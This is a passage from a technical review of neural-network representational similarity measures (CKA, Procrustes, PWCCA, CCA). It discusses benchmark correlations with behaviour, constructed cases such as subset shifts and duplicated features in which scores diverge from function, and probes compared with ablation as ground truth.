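Ding and colleagues used 100 BERT base models that McCoy, Min and Linzen had fine-tuned on MNLI and made public. All 100 started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. Their accuracy was similar on ordinary MNLI sentences but ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent on part of HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. In that part, the second sentence repeats words from the first but does not follow from it, as with "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". A network that relies on shared words wrongly answers that it does.

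Changing the seed can therefore change what a network does, and a measure that detects this change may be correct. All three measures correlated with HANS accuracy, although the activations came from ordinary MNLI sentences. PWCCA had the highest average correlation, 0.568. Some of the seed sensitivity that counted against it in the first test may therefore reflect a real difference. However, this evidence covers only fine-tuning seeds. The networks in the first test had different pretraining seeds, and PWCCA's large distances between seeds still hurt its performance on the layer-depth benchmark, which also varied the pretraining seed.

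The averages hide a large change from layer to layer:

| Layer | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.361 | 0.405 | 0.388 |
| 4 | 0.543 | 0.506 | 0.552 | 0.555 |
| 6 | 0.629 | 0.641 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 7 | 0.647 | 0.658 | 0.647 | 0.653 |
| 8 | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.653 | 0.651 |
| 9 | 0.589 | 0.419 | 0.641 | 0.662 |
| 12 | 0.465 | 0.192 | 0.574 | 0.609 |

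CKA leads by only about 0.01 at layers 6 and 7, then drops to 0.192 at layer 12. Someone who tested only layer 7 would conclude that the choice of measure hardly matters, whereas testing only layer 12 would make CKA look nearly useless.

Ding and colleagues suggest that CKA tracks out-of-distribution accuracy poorly because the largest singular values dominate it. This could also explain the drop. Fine-tuning may increase the variance in the last layers along the directions that separate the MNLI answers, leaving whatever distinguishes good from bad networks on HANS in directions with less variance. Checking this would require comparing the variances along the components at layers 7 and 12.

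They used a bootstrap to test whether the differences between measures could be due to chance. They drew 100 networks with replacement from the original 100, took the most accurate one drawn as the reference, and computed the three correlations and their differences. After 2,000 repetitions, they counted a difference as significant if the middle 95 per cent of its values excluded zero. From layer 8 onwards, PWCCA did significantly better than Procrustes, and Procrustes did significantly better than CKA. In the earlier layers, the differences were only sometimes significant. The overall order they report, PWCCA first and CKA last, therefore holds only for the deeper layers.

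They also conclude that the measures can detect differences in out-of-distribution behaviour without any out-of-distribution data. Computing the distances requires no HANS sentences, but they are measured from the network with the highest accuracy on HANS, and finding that network requires testing all the networks on HANS. The result shows that activations on ordinary inputs carry information about behaviour on unusual ones, but a researcher without out-of-distribution data would not know which network to measure from, and so could not use the distances to pick the most robust network.

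### The challenge sets

No measure did well on the fourth benchmark. For the language part, Ding and colleagues combined ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds to get 100 BERT medium models, each with 8 layers of 512 neurons. They tested the models on two sets of difficult sentence pairs. The Antonymy test relies on words with opposite meanings, and the Numerical test requires reasoning about quantities.

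Correlations on the Antonymy test were weak but mostly positive. They reached 0.346 for PWCCA at layer 6 and fell to between 0.004 and 0.123 at the last layer. On the Numerical test, PWCCA averaged 0.031, almost exactly what the reference alone would give an unrelated measure. CKA reached 0.260 at layer 6 and 0.250 at layer 7, but with three measures, eight layers and two tests, a few such values could arise by chance.

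The image experiments used 100 ResNet-14 networks that differed only in their training seed. They were tested on CIFAR-10C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test pictures with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise or fog. The average correlations of 0.060 and 0.057 were barely above the 0.03 expected by chance, but the sign varied with the corruption. For Procrustes, the correlation was 0.171 with one type of noise and −0.225 with altered contrast. On the contrast pictures, networks farther from the best one therefore tended to be more accurate than those closer to it.

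Ding and colleagues suggest that the networks may have differed less in accuracy than they did on HANS, leaving less variation for a distance to track, or that it may be harder to account for pretraining and fine-tuning seeds at once. The second explanation can't apply to the ResNets, which had only one training phase. A third possibility is that none of these measures capture the relevant information, such as how a network processes blurred pictures. The activations came from clean pictures, and two networks can respond similarly to those but differently to blurred ones.

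### The reference, shared seeds and the range of networks

Ding and colleagues choose the most accurate representation as the reference because, they reason, bad networks can fail in different ways and so resemble one another less than good ones do. Two equally inaccurate networks that make different mistakes have an accuracy gap of 0, yet a good measure should place them far apart. If either were the reference, this pair would count against the measure. When the most accurate network is the reference, distance from it is more likely to grow as accuracy falls.

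The choice doesn't remove the problem entirely. Ranking networks by their accuracy gap from the best network just reverses the accuracy ranking, so two networks with the same accuracy always have the same gap, however much their answers differ. Every distance is also measured from that one network, so if it is unusual in a way unrelated to its accuracy, all the distances are affected. Repeating the calculation with each of the five most accurate networks as the reference would show how much this matters. The bootstrap on HANS partly does this, because about 37 per cent of the samples leave out the best network and need a different reference.

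Shared seeds make the reported p-values unreliable. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the observed one if the two quantities were unrelated, and the usual calculation assumes independent observations. The 120 representations in the layer-depth benchmark come from only ten networks, and the 140 in each deletion set also come from ten. The 100 BERT medium models share ten pretraining seeds. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this and applied the bootstrap only to HANS, where the 100 fine-tuning seeds are independent. They note that a proper correction would tend to raise the p-values, so results that were not significant, such as most of those on the Numerical test, would stay that way. For the first two benchmarks, resampling whole networks instead of single representations would give more accurate error bars, though they would still be wide with only ten networks.

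The total size of the benchmarks, 30,480 examples, is misleading for the same reason. CIFAR-10C accounts for 26,600 of them, because each of its 100 networks counts once for every combination of 14 layers and 19 corruptions. Together, the benchmarks use only about 300 networks, from two families, BERT and ResNet. Ding and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adding networks with other architectures, different amounts of training data or shuffled labels. Another option would be to use a different ground truth, such as the effect of an ablation on the network's output.

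### Procrustes in later correlation tests

Two later projects can be used to check whether Procrustes remained consistent. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 image networks on 20 datasets. Some datasets altered familiar pictures, for instance by reducing them to silhouettes, and others introduced new tasks such as recognising flowers.

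They trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and compared the classifiers' behaviour in several ways, including whether two networks got the same pictures right and whether they confused the same classes. This gives every pair of networks a behavioural similarity, which can be low even if the two are equally accurate. They then correlated these values with the representational similarities over all pairs, so they needed no reference. The average correlations over the datasets were:

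| Measure | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| Mean CCA | 0.22 |

Representational similarity analysis and linear predictivity are both common in neuroscience. Representational similarity analysis correlates two tables of dissimilarities between inputs, one for each network. Linear predictivity measures how accurately a regression predicts one network's activations from the other's.

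Like the 2021 benchmarks, this result places Procrustes near the top, but it provides little evidence about subtle differences. The 19 networks included untrained versions of AlexNet, ResNet and two Transformers, which behave very differently from trained networks. If there were four untrained networks, 60 of the 171 pairs combined a trained network with an untrained one. Procrustes separated the two groups especially well and mean CCA did so poorly, so this one contrast may account for much of the gap in the table. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on coarse distinctions and did not fully explore differences in initialisation.

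*ReSi*, the benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues, covers the opposite case. For its accuracy test, they trained groups of ten networks that differed only in their seed. Across the 45 pairs in each group, they correlated the similarity of the two networks' last hidden layers with the difference in their accuracy on ordinary test data. The table shows the Spearman correlations for language models. A positive value means that less similar networks tended to have larger accuracy gaps, and a dash means the calculation failed.

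| Network and task | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| ALBERT, MNLI | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| SmolLM2, MNLI | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| BERT, SST-2 | −0.14 | −0.06 | −0.33 |
| ALBERT, SST-2 | 0.34 | 0.66 | – |
| SmolLM2, SST-2 | 0.46 | 0.48 | – |

CKA has a higher value than Procrustes in five of the six rows. For the seven image classifiers trained on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the values average 0.05 for Procrustes and 0.01 for CKA. For networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, both averages are about zero. Procrustes no longer has the advantage it had in the 2021 results, and no other measure has a clear advantage either.

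Small accuracy gaps are a likely reason for the low values. Ding and colleagues' 100 ResNets had an average accuracy of 90.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. The ImageNet-100 test in *ReSi* used 5,000 pictures. If exactly one of two networks is right on 15 per cent of these, the choice of test pictures alone gives their accuracy gap a standard error of about half a point. When the true gaps are smaller than that, the observed ranking mostly reflects chance, and no similarity measure could correlate strongly with it. On HANS, accuracies differed by tens of points, so chance affected the ranking much less.

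A second test in *ReSi* supports this explanation. It used the same networks but replaced the accuracy gap with the difference in their predicted probabilities on each image or sentence. For BERT on SST-2, the correlation rose from −0.14 to 0.40 for Procrustes and from −0.06 to 0.48 for CKA, but stayed at about −0.32 for PWCCA. Changing the seed had changed the networks' predictions, and Procrustes and CKA detected this even though it did not show in overall accuracy.

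Across all six tests, Klabunde and colleagues found that Procrustes consistently ranked in the top half of the 24 measures, while CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image classifiers and eleventh for graph networks. They also tested a version of Procrustes that centres the activations but does not scale them to norm 1. On BERT with film reviews, this version separated networks trained on true and random labels much better than the scaled version did, scoring 0.86 rather than 0.49. In the accuracy test on the same task, its correlation was 0.10, compared with −0.14 for the scaled version. A change in preprocessing can therefore matter as much as the choice between Procrustes and CKA.

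## Constructed cases in which the score and the function come apart

When a measure fails to track accuracy across a set of trained networks, the measure may be flawed, or the networks may barely differ. A constructed case removes this ambiguity. A researcher either changes a representation without changing its function and measures how the score changes, or deliberately raises the score and checks what information the resulting representation contains. Most of this work concerns linear CKA because many studies rely on it.

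### Shifting part of a representation

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens to CKA when some of the points in a representation move together. Take a representation $A$ with $n$ inputs and make a copy. In the copy, leave a group $S$ of inputs in place and move the activations of all the other inputs by the same amount $c$ in the same direction $v$. If $S$ contains a share $\rho$ of the inputs, then as $c$ grows, the CKA similarity between $A$ and the copy approaches

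$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|m_S\|^2}{\frac1n\sum_i\|a_i\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathcal R}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the centred activation vector of input $i$, $m_S$ is the average of these vectors over $S$, and $\mathcal R$ is the participation ratio of $A$, an estimate of how many directions the variance of $A$ occupies. The expression does not contain $v$, so $v$ can be any direction.

After centring, the shift adds $c^2uu^\top$ to the copy's table of dot products, where $u_i$ is $-(1-\rho)$ for the inputs that stayed and $\rho$ for those that moved. For large $c$ this term dominates, so the table shows only which of the two groups each input belongs to. Its CKA with the full table $K=A^\top A$ therefore approaches $u^\top Ku/(\|u\|^2\|K\|_F)$. Substituting $\|Au\|=n\rho\|m_S\|$ and $\|u\|^2=n\rho(1-\rho)$ gives the formula.

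The first factor depends only on the size of the group. It is 1 when half of the inputs move and close to 0 when $S$ is small. The whole expression has the same value whichever group moves, because centring keeps only the groups' relative positions. The second factor compares the group's average with the typical input. If the group's average equals the overall average, this factor and the limit are both 0. The third factor raises the limit for representations that spread over many directions, but Davari and colleagues note that trained networks usually occupy far fewer directions than they have neurons.

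Suppose only one of 10,000 inputs moves, its original squared length is average, and the participation ratio is 25. As that input moves farther away, the score approaches $\frac{1}{9{,}999}\times 1\times 5$, or about 0.0005. Two representations that agree exactly on the other 9,999 inputs would count as almost completely dissimilar.

The limit does not tell us how far the input has to move. If the shift goes in a direction that $A$ does not use, the similarity for any $c$ is

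$$\frac{\|K\|_F^2+c^2\,u^\top Ku}{\|K\|_F\sqrt{\|K\|_F^2+2c^2\,u^\top Ku+c^4\|u\|^4}}.$$

The next table gives values for 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 25. The unit for the shift is the typical length, which is the root-mean-square length of the centred activation vectors. For the class of 1,000 inputs, the second factor in the formula is 0.2.

| What moves | Shift of 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Limit |
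|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.20 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |
| A class of 1,000 inputs | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

A lone outlier has to move about 59 typical lengths before CKA falls to one half, whereas a class containing a tenth of the data has to move only a little more than 2. As the shift grows, CKA approaches a higher limit for the class than for the outlier, but a shift of ordinary size is enough to nearly reach the class's limit.

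Debiased CKA drops the diagonal of the table of dot products to correct for small samples, which also makes it insensitive to a single outlier. An input that moves in an unused direction changes only its dot product with itself, so the debiased score stays at 1. The score does fall when two outliers move together, because their dot product with each other lies off the diagonal. A shift of 100 then lowers it to 0.14.

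The Procrustes distance rises more slowly than the CKA distance. With a single outlier shifted by 100, it is 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the CKA distance is 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the shift grows, however, the Procrustes distance also approaches its maximum, with a limit of 1.98. The mean CCA distance barely changes. A shift along one direction leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged, so at most one of the $p$ canonical correlations can change, and the distance cannot exceed $1/p$.

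### The same boundary and the same margin

A shift of this kind need not affect what a classifier can do. Suppose a linear classifier separates the group $S$ from the rest by checking whether $w^\top a$ exceeds a threshold $k$. The inputs with $w^\top a=k$ form its boundary, called a hyperplane, and the empty gap on either side of it is the margin. Davari and colleagues choose a direction $v$ perpendicular to $w$. Then

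$$w^\top(a+cv)=w^\top a,$$

so every input stays on its own side of the boundary and at the same distance from it, however large $c$ is. In the earlier drawing of cats and dogs, this amounts to sliding all the dogs along the diagonal. The line between the animals still separates them perfectly, and by the same margin, while CKA between the two drawings falls.

The shift also has no effect on the next layer of a network if that layer's weight vectors are perpendicular to $v$. Judged by the probe, the large CKA distance is therefore a false positive. Kornblith and colleagues' point about scale and learning still applies, but it does not justify inferring that two layers with a low CKA score contain different information.

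Davari and colleagues first tested the effect on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional unit cube and another 10,000 from a neighbouring cube, then moved the second cube away in a random direction. CKA quickly fell below 0.2, although each cube kept its internal arrangement and the two remained separate. This agrees with the theorem, which gives a limit of about 0.11. The formula for finite shifts gives a CKA of 0.2 after a move of 11 units, which is less than the distance of about 13 units between two random points in the same cube.

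CKA also fell with a Gaussian kernel, which scores two inputs by how close together they lie. The score was unaffected only when the kernel was very narrow, and Davari and colleagues point out that such a kernel captures only very local relationships and is much less informative in general.

They then used the last hidden layer of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images. A linear classifier separated the ten classes with about 91 per cent accuracy. They moved one class at a time in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA soon dropped to almost 0, even though a single linear classifier still labelled more than 90 per cent of the images correctly in both the original and shifted representations. Moving one image also lowered CKA, but it took a much larger shift, as the table above would suggest.

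### Dominant inputs and made-to-order CKA maps

Researchers often compute CKA between every pair of layers in a network and draw the results as a square map. In very wide or deep networks, these maps tend to show a large bright block, meaning that many later layers have nearly the same representations according to CKA. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the block to a small number of dominant inputs with similar characteristics, so it may not mean that those layers add little. Davari and colleagues see the block as a naturally occurring case of the effect their theorem describes.

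An outlier raises CKA when the same input is an outlier in both layers, as in the block, and lowers it when only one layer has the outlier, as in the theorem. Two unrelated layers with 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 25 have an ordinary CKA of about 0.0025. If one input lies 100 typical lengths out in both layers, CKA rises to 0.96. If the layers are instead identical except that only one has this outlier, CKA is 0.20.

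Davari and colleagues also asked how freely they could change a network's CKA map without harming the network. They continued training the network to keep its outputs close to the original ones while bringing its CKA map close to a chosen target. Whenever accuracy on held-out images fell too far, the procedure gave less weight to matching the target map. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

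| Target for the CKA map | Convolutional network | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9 | 88.7 |
| First and last layers alike | 85.4 | 88.3 |
| All layers alike | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| All layers unlike | 85.4 | 85.2 |

Only the last target reduced accuracy substantially, and only for the Transformer. With other targets, the convolutional network's CKA map roughly took the shape of a Christmas tree, a carrot or a sword, while its accuracy stayed between 85.3 and 85.7 per cent. Wide ResNet-34 networks acquired nearly the same map as a thin one, and their accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points. These experiments used a debiased form of CKA, so bias from small samples doesn't explain the results.

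Networks with similar test accuracy could still behave differently, as the BERT models did on HANS. Davari and colleagues therefore tested the convolutional networks on the corrupted pictures of CIFAR-10C. The original network averaged 66.0 per cent accuracy and the altered ones between 65.5 and 66.0, so a large loss of robustness is unlikely, though the networks could still err on different pictures.

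Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had all become alike under CKA, and found that a group of inputs from a single class had moved far away from the rest. Training had produced this subset shift even though nothing specified how the network should change its CKA map. But the optimisation rewarded any change that easily altered CKA, so this is evidence about the easiest way to manipulate the measure, not about what ordinary training does.

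### Irrelevant activity and duplicated features

Adding activity that the task does not need can also lower CKA. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) ran into this problem in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*. To get a network to solve a task in a new way, they penalized it during training for resembling a reference network they had already trained. When the penalty was CKA, the second network could reduce it without finding a new solution. It could keep a version of the reference solution in some directions and fill the others with irrelevant activity, which can push CKA arbitrarily close to 0.

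If the added activity is uncorrelated with the original, CKA between the original layer and the extended one is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i c_i^2}{\sum_i c_i^2+\sum_j e_j^2}},$$

where $c_i$ are the variances along the original components and $e_j$ those along the added ones. The four-component layer used earlier had variances of 100, 10, 1 and 1. Adding one direction of noise with a variance of 300 lowers CKA to 0.32, although all four original components are still there and a probe can read everything it could read before.

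Qian and Pehlevan avoided the problem by measuring how well the extended layer linearly predicts the original. In this example, it explains all of the variance. Prediction in the other direction explains only 27 per cent, because the original layer cannot predict the noise. Adding noise therefore can't evade a penalty on their measure. They note that CCA also avoids the problem but takes slightly more computation.

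With this penalty, the networks found new solutions. In one task, a network had to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue indicated. Forty ordinary networks, trained from different seeds and starting scales, all stored the running total as a position along a line of nearly stable states. The penalised networks used oscillating activity instead, and a separate comparison of the networks' dynamics also distinguished them from the ordinary ones. Here, low similarity reflected a different method for the same task, which is a functional difference if function means the method, but not if it means the answer.

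CKA can also fall without any noise. *Contravariance Theory* constructs two networks that compute exactly the same function from two features, where a feature is the activation pattern of one neuron over the inputs. The features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Network $A$ contains $M$ copies of the first feature and one of the second, and network $B$ has one copy of the first and $M$ of the second. Each network divides the outgoing weight of a duplicated feature equally among its copies, so the next layer receives the same total. The similarity is

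$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{2M}{M^2+1}.$$

Suppose two layers encode the same two uncorrelated features with equal variance, but one layer contains k copies of the first feature and one of the second, while the other contains one copy of the first and k of the second. The linear CKA between them is 0.80 for two copies, 0.20 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. The Procrustes distance, with both layers scaled to unit Frobenius norm, rises from 0.85 for ten copies to 1.60 for a hundred. CCA gives a distance of 0 for any number of copies, provided it ignores the duplicate directions, because each layer is a linear transformation of the other.

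The proposed remedy reduces each set of duplicates to one feature and scales all features to the same length before computing CKA. In this example, the corrected score is 1. The correction assumes that a researcher can identify the distinct features, and weighting all features equally discards information about how strongly the network relies on each one. In comparisons with brains, it also can't recover features that nobody recorded.

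Brain recordings can produce a similar distortion even without duplication in the brain itself. Neurons with similar responses often lie next to each other, so an electrode array placed in one patch records the same kind of feature many times. For an idealised layer with $K$ equally strong, unrelated patches, *Contravariance Theory* calculates that representational similarity analysis between the whole layer and a recording from one patch gives a score of $1/\sqrt K$, or 0.25 for 16 patches, and that recording more neurons from the same patch does not raise it.

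### High scores without the task information

The opposite construction keeps the score high without preserving the function. Cloos and colleagues did this by adjusting random noise until it scored as similar to recordings from monkeys. The monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion. Cloos and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell from the adjusted noise whether the task called for attending to colour or motion.

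Synthetic data reached a CKA score close to 1 without the full task information when compared with recordings from the frontal eye field, a brain region involved in directing gaze. Ordinary linear regression, which predicts the recordings from the synthetic data, failed in the same way. Cross-validation and a penalty on large weights did not reliably help, since for some penalties the score was still near its maximum while task information was missing. Even for a single measure, the score needed to indicate task information varied between datasets. An angular Procrustes score of about 0.5 was enough on one set of recordings, but the frontal eye field required more than 0.8.

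Cloos and colleagues decoded the task from the real recordings after keeping only the largest principal components. They needed several components to recover all the task information, so a measure that depends mostly on the first few can be high even when the rest are missing. They illustrated this with a reference dataset of two components. If the second has a tenth of the variance of the first, data that lack it entirely can still reach a CKA of 0.995, but an angular Procrustes score of only 0.80. In this example, any CKA below 0.995 is therefore compatible with the complete absence of the second component.

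Good decoding does not prove that a dataset closely matches the real recordings. Some of the synthetic datasets encoded the task better than the recordings did. Cloos and colleagues suspected that the optimisation had removed noise, but deleting the small components of the recordings did not reproduce the improvement, and they did not identify the cause.

Optimising random numbers towards a high score is an extreme case, and Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that the path the numbers take depends on the optimiser as well as the measure. They also compared task-trained recurrent networks with two sets of neural recordings, which is closer to normal practice. The measures disagreed about which networks were most like the brain, and even about whether the networks did better than two baselines made from altered versions of the recordings. A conclusion about brain-likeness can therefore depend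 on the choice of measure, although the disagreement doesn't show which measure was wrong without an independent standard.

A score close enough to 1 does guarantee something. *Contravariance Theory* proves that the error left after the best rotation and scaling has an upper limit. As a share of the target layer's variance, the limit is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r\,(1-\mathrm{CKA})}{\mathcal R}},$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the target's participation ratio and $r$ is at most the number of neurons in the two layers together. For two layers of 768 neurons and a participation ratio of 25, a CKA of 0.99 gives a limit of 1.1 in the worst case. That is no guarantee at all, because predicting the average for every input already achieves 1. At 0.9999 the limit is 0.11. The real error may be much smaller, but even then the missing share could include the small direction that separates cats from dogs.

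### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks can also score as similar because they processed the same images. Davari and colleagues compared a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with two others, one trained on the same images with random labels and one untrained. In the early layers, CKA between the first network and each of the others was fairly high, whether or not they started from the same seed. Yet their filters looked completely different, and linear probes on these layers differed in accuracy.

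A likely explanation is that early layers, even random ones, preserve much of the similarity between the input images. Two photographs of blue sky have similar pixels, so they tend to produce similar activations in almost any network. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They propose using regression to estimate how much of each layer's similarity matrix can be predicted from similarities between the raw inputs, and comparing only what remains.

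Suppose each of two layers has a similarity table that is the sum of the input similarity table and a part specific to that layer. The two layer-specific parts are orthogonal to each other and to the input table, and each has half the input table's norm. CKA between the layers is then $1/(1+0.25)=0.8$, entirely because both contain the input table. Correcting for input similarity reduces it to 0. The correction can also remove too much. If images of the same class have similar pixels, it removes some of the agreement between two networks that comes from both having learned the class.

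The choice of stimuli can also produce misleading scores at any depth. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) argue in *Some Pitfalls of Measuring Representational Similarity Using Representational Similarity Analysis* that confounds in the stimuli can give dissimilar systems high scores. Suppose one system represents only which of ten objects a picture shows, and another represents only which of ten backgrounds it has. If every object always appears on its own background, the two representations are identical under every measure discussed here, although only the first system could still identify an object shown on a different background.

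The confound need not be perfect. Let a share $q$ of the pictures show the object on its usual background and spread the rest evenly over the other nine. CKA between the two systems is then

$$\left(q-\frac{1-q}{9}\right)^2,$$

which is 0.79 when $q=0.9$. Each canonical correlation is 0.89. The shuffled baseline gives no warning, because shuffling breaks the link between objects and backgrounds along with everything else, and the observed score stands far above it. No choice among the five distances solves this problem. The researcher needs pictures in which object and background vary independently, and with those CKA falls to about 0.

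### Too sensitive and too insensitive

A single outlier can thus change CKA sharply, yet removing 700 principal components from BERT's representations barely changed it. Both errors occur because CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance. In the outlier example, the original variance sums to 1 and is spread equally over 25 directions, so the squared variances sum to 0.04. Moving one input by 100 typical lengths adds a direction with a variance of about 1, which then accounts for $1/1.04$, or 96 per cent, of the summed squared variances.

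Removing the new direction from the altered copy restores the original layer, so adding an outlier is the reverse of deleting a very large component. The earlier formula for deletions therefore applies, and it gives $\sqrt{0.04/1.04} \approx 0.20$, the same similarity as in the table. CKA responds to how much variance a change involves, but the effect on function depends on which direction is changed.

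Shifts, noise and duplicates show failures of specificity because they produce a large distance but are harmless to a suitable probe, while deleted components and missing task variables show failures of sensitivity. Moving the detection threshold can't fix both kinds of failure, because in these examples the harmless change produces the larger distance. A threshold high enough to tolerate the shifted class, whose CKA distance is 0.87 after a shift of 10, would miss the deletions by an even wider margin.

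Switching to CCA would avoid the false alarms from shifts and duplicates but bring back its sensitivity to faint noise. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together and relating each result to the kind of similarity that the measure captures. They suggest Procrustes as one addition that is easy to interpret.

### How common such shifts are

One could object that these cases are artificial, since networks are not normally trained to draw Christmas trees and inputs are rarely 100 times as far out as usual. Davari and colleagues largely accept this. They write that some of the problematic transformations "are not necessarily encountered in many applications" and that they do not mean to cast doubt on earlier work with CKA. They see more reason for caution when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, as with pretrained models downloaded from the internet.

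Nobody seems to have published a count of how often large subset shifts occur across ordinary trained networks. The best evidence that they occur at all is the block structure in wide and deep networks, where a few dominant inputs unintentionally shaped the maps. But this evidence comes from image classifiers with unusually large capacity for their task, and it doesn't show how many published CKA values would change if the dominant inputs were absent.

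Less extreme shifts are more plausible. Separating classes helps a classifier, and in the example with 1,000 inputs, a shift of only about two typical lengths was enough to halve CKA. Two networks could differ by that much if one separated a class more widely than the other. Duplicated features can also arise without deliberate construction, since a wide layer can contain several neurons that respond alike. *Contravariance Theory* concludes that a low raw CKA proves little by itself, but its results for trained networks rely on the assumption that the networks contain no redundant neurons, which it leaves to future work to test.

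A single outlier has more effect when there are fewer inputs. It starts to matter when its squared distance from the average, divided by the typical squared distance, approaches $n/\sqrt{\mathcal R}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $\mathcal R$ is the participation ratio. If $\mathcal R = 25$, the outlier's distance must be about 45 times the typical distance for 10,000 inputs, but only about 7 times for 250. Studies that compare a network with a brain on a few hundred pictures are therefore more vulnerable to outliers than studies that use a full test set.

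Anyone with the activations can check whether a few extreme inputs dominate a comparison by removing the 1 per cent of inputs farthest from the average in either layer, centring the rest again and recomputing CKA. In the example of two unrelated layers with a shared outlier, the score would drop from 0.96 to below 0.01. A stable score would rule out a few extreme inputs as the cause, but a shift of a whole class could still be responsible.

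## Information a probe can read and information the network uses

Many of the tests so far use a probe's accuracy as the ground truth, but that accuracy doesn't show whether the network's later layers use the information the probe finds. If they don't, a probe-based test may penalize a measure for failing to detect the loss of information that the network doesn't use.

The psychologists Alvarez and Konkle distinguish a representation that only encodes something from one that the system uses, in brains as well as artificial networks. They argue that representational similarity analysis has little ability to capture whether the system uses a representation.

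The objection affects some of the earlier results more than others. The HANS accuracy that Ding and colleagues used came from whole networks, so it reflects what those networks did. Their deletion test relied on a probe for sentiment in film reviews, attached to a pretrained BERT. BERT itself has no output for sentiment, so we can't tell from the test whether it used the lost information. Bo and colleagues also relied on newly trained linear classifiers for the behaviour they compared.

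### A copy that the output does not depend on

Suppose a layer has three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 are both +1 for photographs of dogs and −1 for photographs of cats. Neuron 3 is +1 for outdoor photographs and −1 for indoor ones, and each animal appears equally often in both settings. The network outputs "dog" when neuron 1 is positive, and the output weights of neurons 2 and 3 are zero.

The table shows the effect of silencing one neuron by setting its activation to zero for every photograph. We train new probes after silencing it and measure the distances between the intact and the altered layer.

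| Silenced | Probe for cat or dog | Probe for indoors or outdoors | Network's own accuracy | Linear CKA distance | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Neuron 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Neuron 3 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0.11 | 0.37 |

Silencing neuron 3 produces the largest distances and makes one of the probes fail, but the network performs as well as before. Silencing neuron 1 reduces the network to guessing, but both probes still work because neuron 2 holds a copy of the label.

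Neurons 1 and 2 have identical activations but different output weights, so a measure based only on activations cannot distinguish them. None of the five distances uses the output weights, so changing how they weight directions could not make them track this network's accuracy.

Probes can also miss information that a network uses. If the task were to say whether a photograph shows either a dog outdoors or a cat indoors, a linear probe on these neurons could classify at most three of the four combinations of animal and setting correctly, while a further layer with a nonlinear function could classify all four.

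### Probes and ablation in four image classifiers

An ablation tests use directly. A researcher silences chosen units, runs the rest of the network and records how much worse it performs. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared ablation with probes in AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For each class of picture, such as the junco, a small bird, they worked layer by layer:

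1. Average each unit's activation over pictures of the class and over pictures of other classes. The difference between the two averages is the unit's selectivity, and its general level of activation is its magnitude.
2. Sort the units into four bands by selectivity, then split each band into four by magnitude. This gives 16 groups with the same number of units.
3. Train a probe on the activations of one group alone.
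4. Silence that group in the network and count how many places the correct class drops in the network's ranking of possible answers.

They did this for 50 classes in AlexNet and eight in each of the other networks. Probes did best on groups at both ends of the selectivity scale, where units respond either much more or much less to the class than to other pictures. But the network depended most on a single group, whose units were the most selective for the class and the most active.

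In AlexNet and VGG16, few groups of units mattered other than the most selective and active one. A probe can use units that stay quiet for juncos to identify them, but the network could still recognise juncos without those units. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, silencing the most selective and active group again did the most damage, though silencing several other groups also had clear effects.

The damage varied a lot. For pictures of bookcases, silencing the most selective and active units in AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the correct answer by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking. For pictures of juncos, silencing any one group of units in any layer lowered it by at most 60 places.

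Ablation also has weaknesses as a ground truth. A unit that outputs 10 for every picture carries no information, but setting it to zero might change the next layer's input as much as zeroing a unit that matters. This could explain part of the link that Hayne, Suresh and colleagues found between magnitude and damage. Replacing each unit's activation with its average instead of zero would remove the information without this shift.

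Ablation can also understate use. If the network in the three-neuron example gave neurons 1 and 2 half the output weight each, silencing either one would leave every answer correct, although the network uses both.

### Similarity measures against both standards

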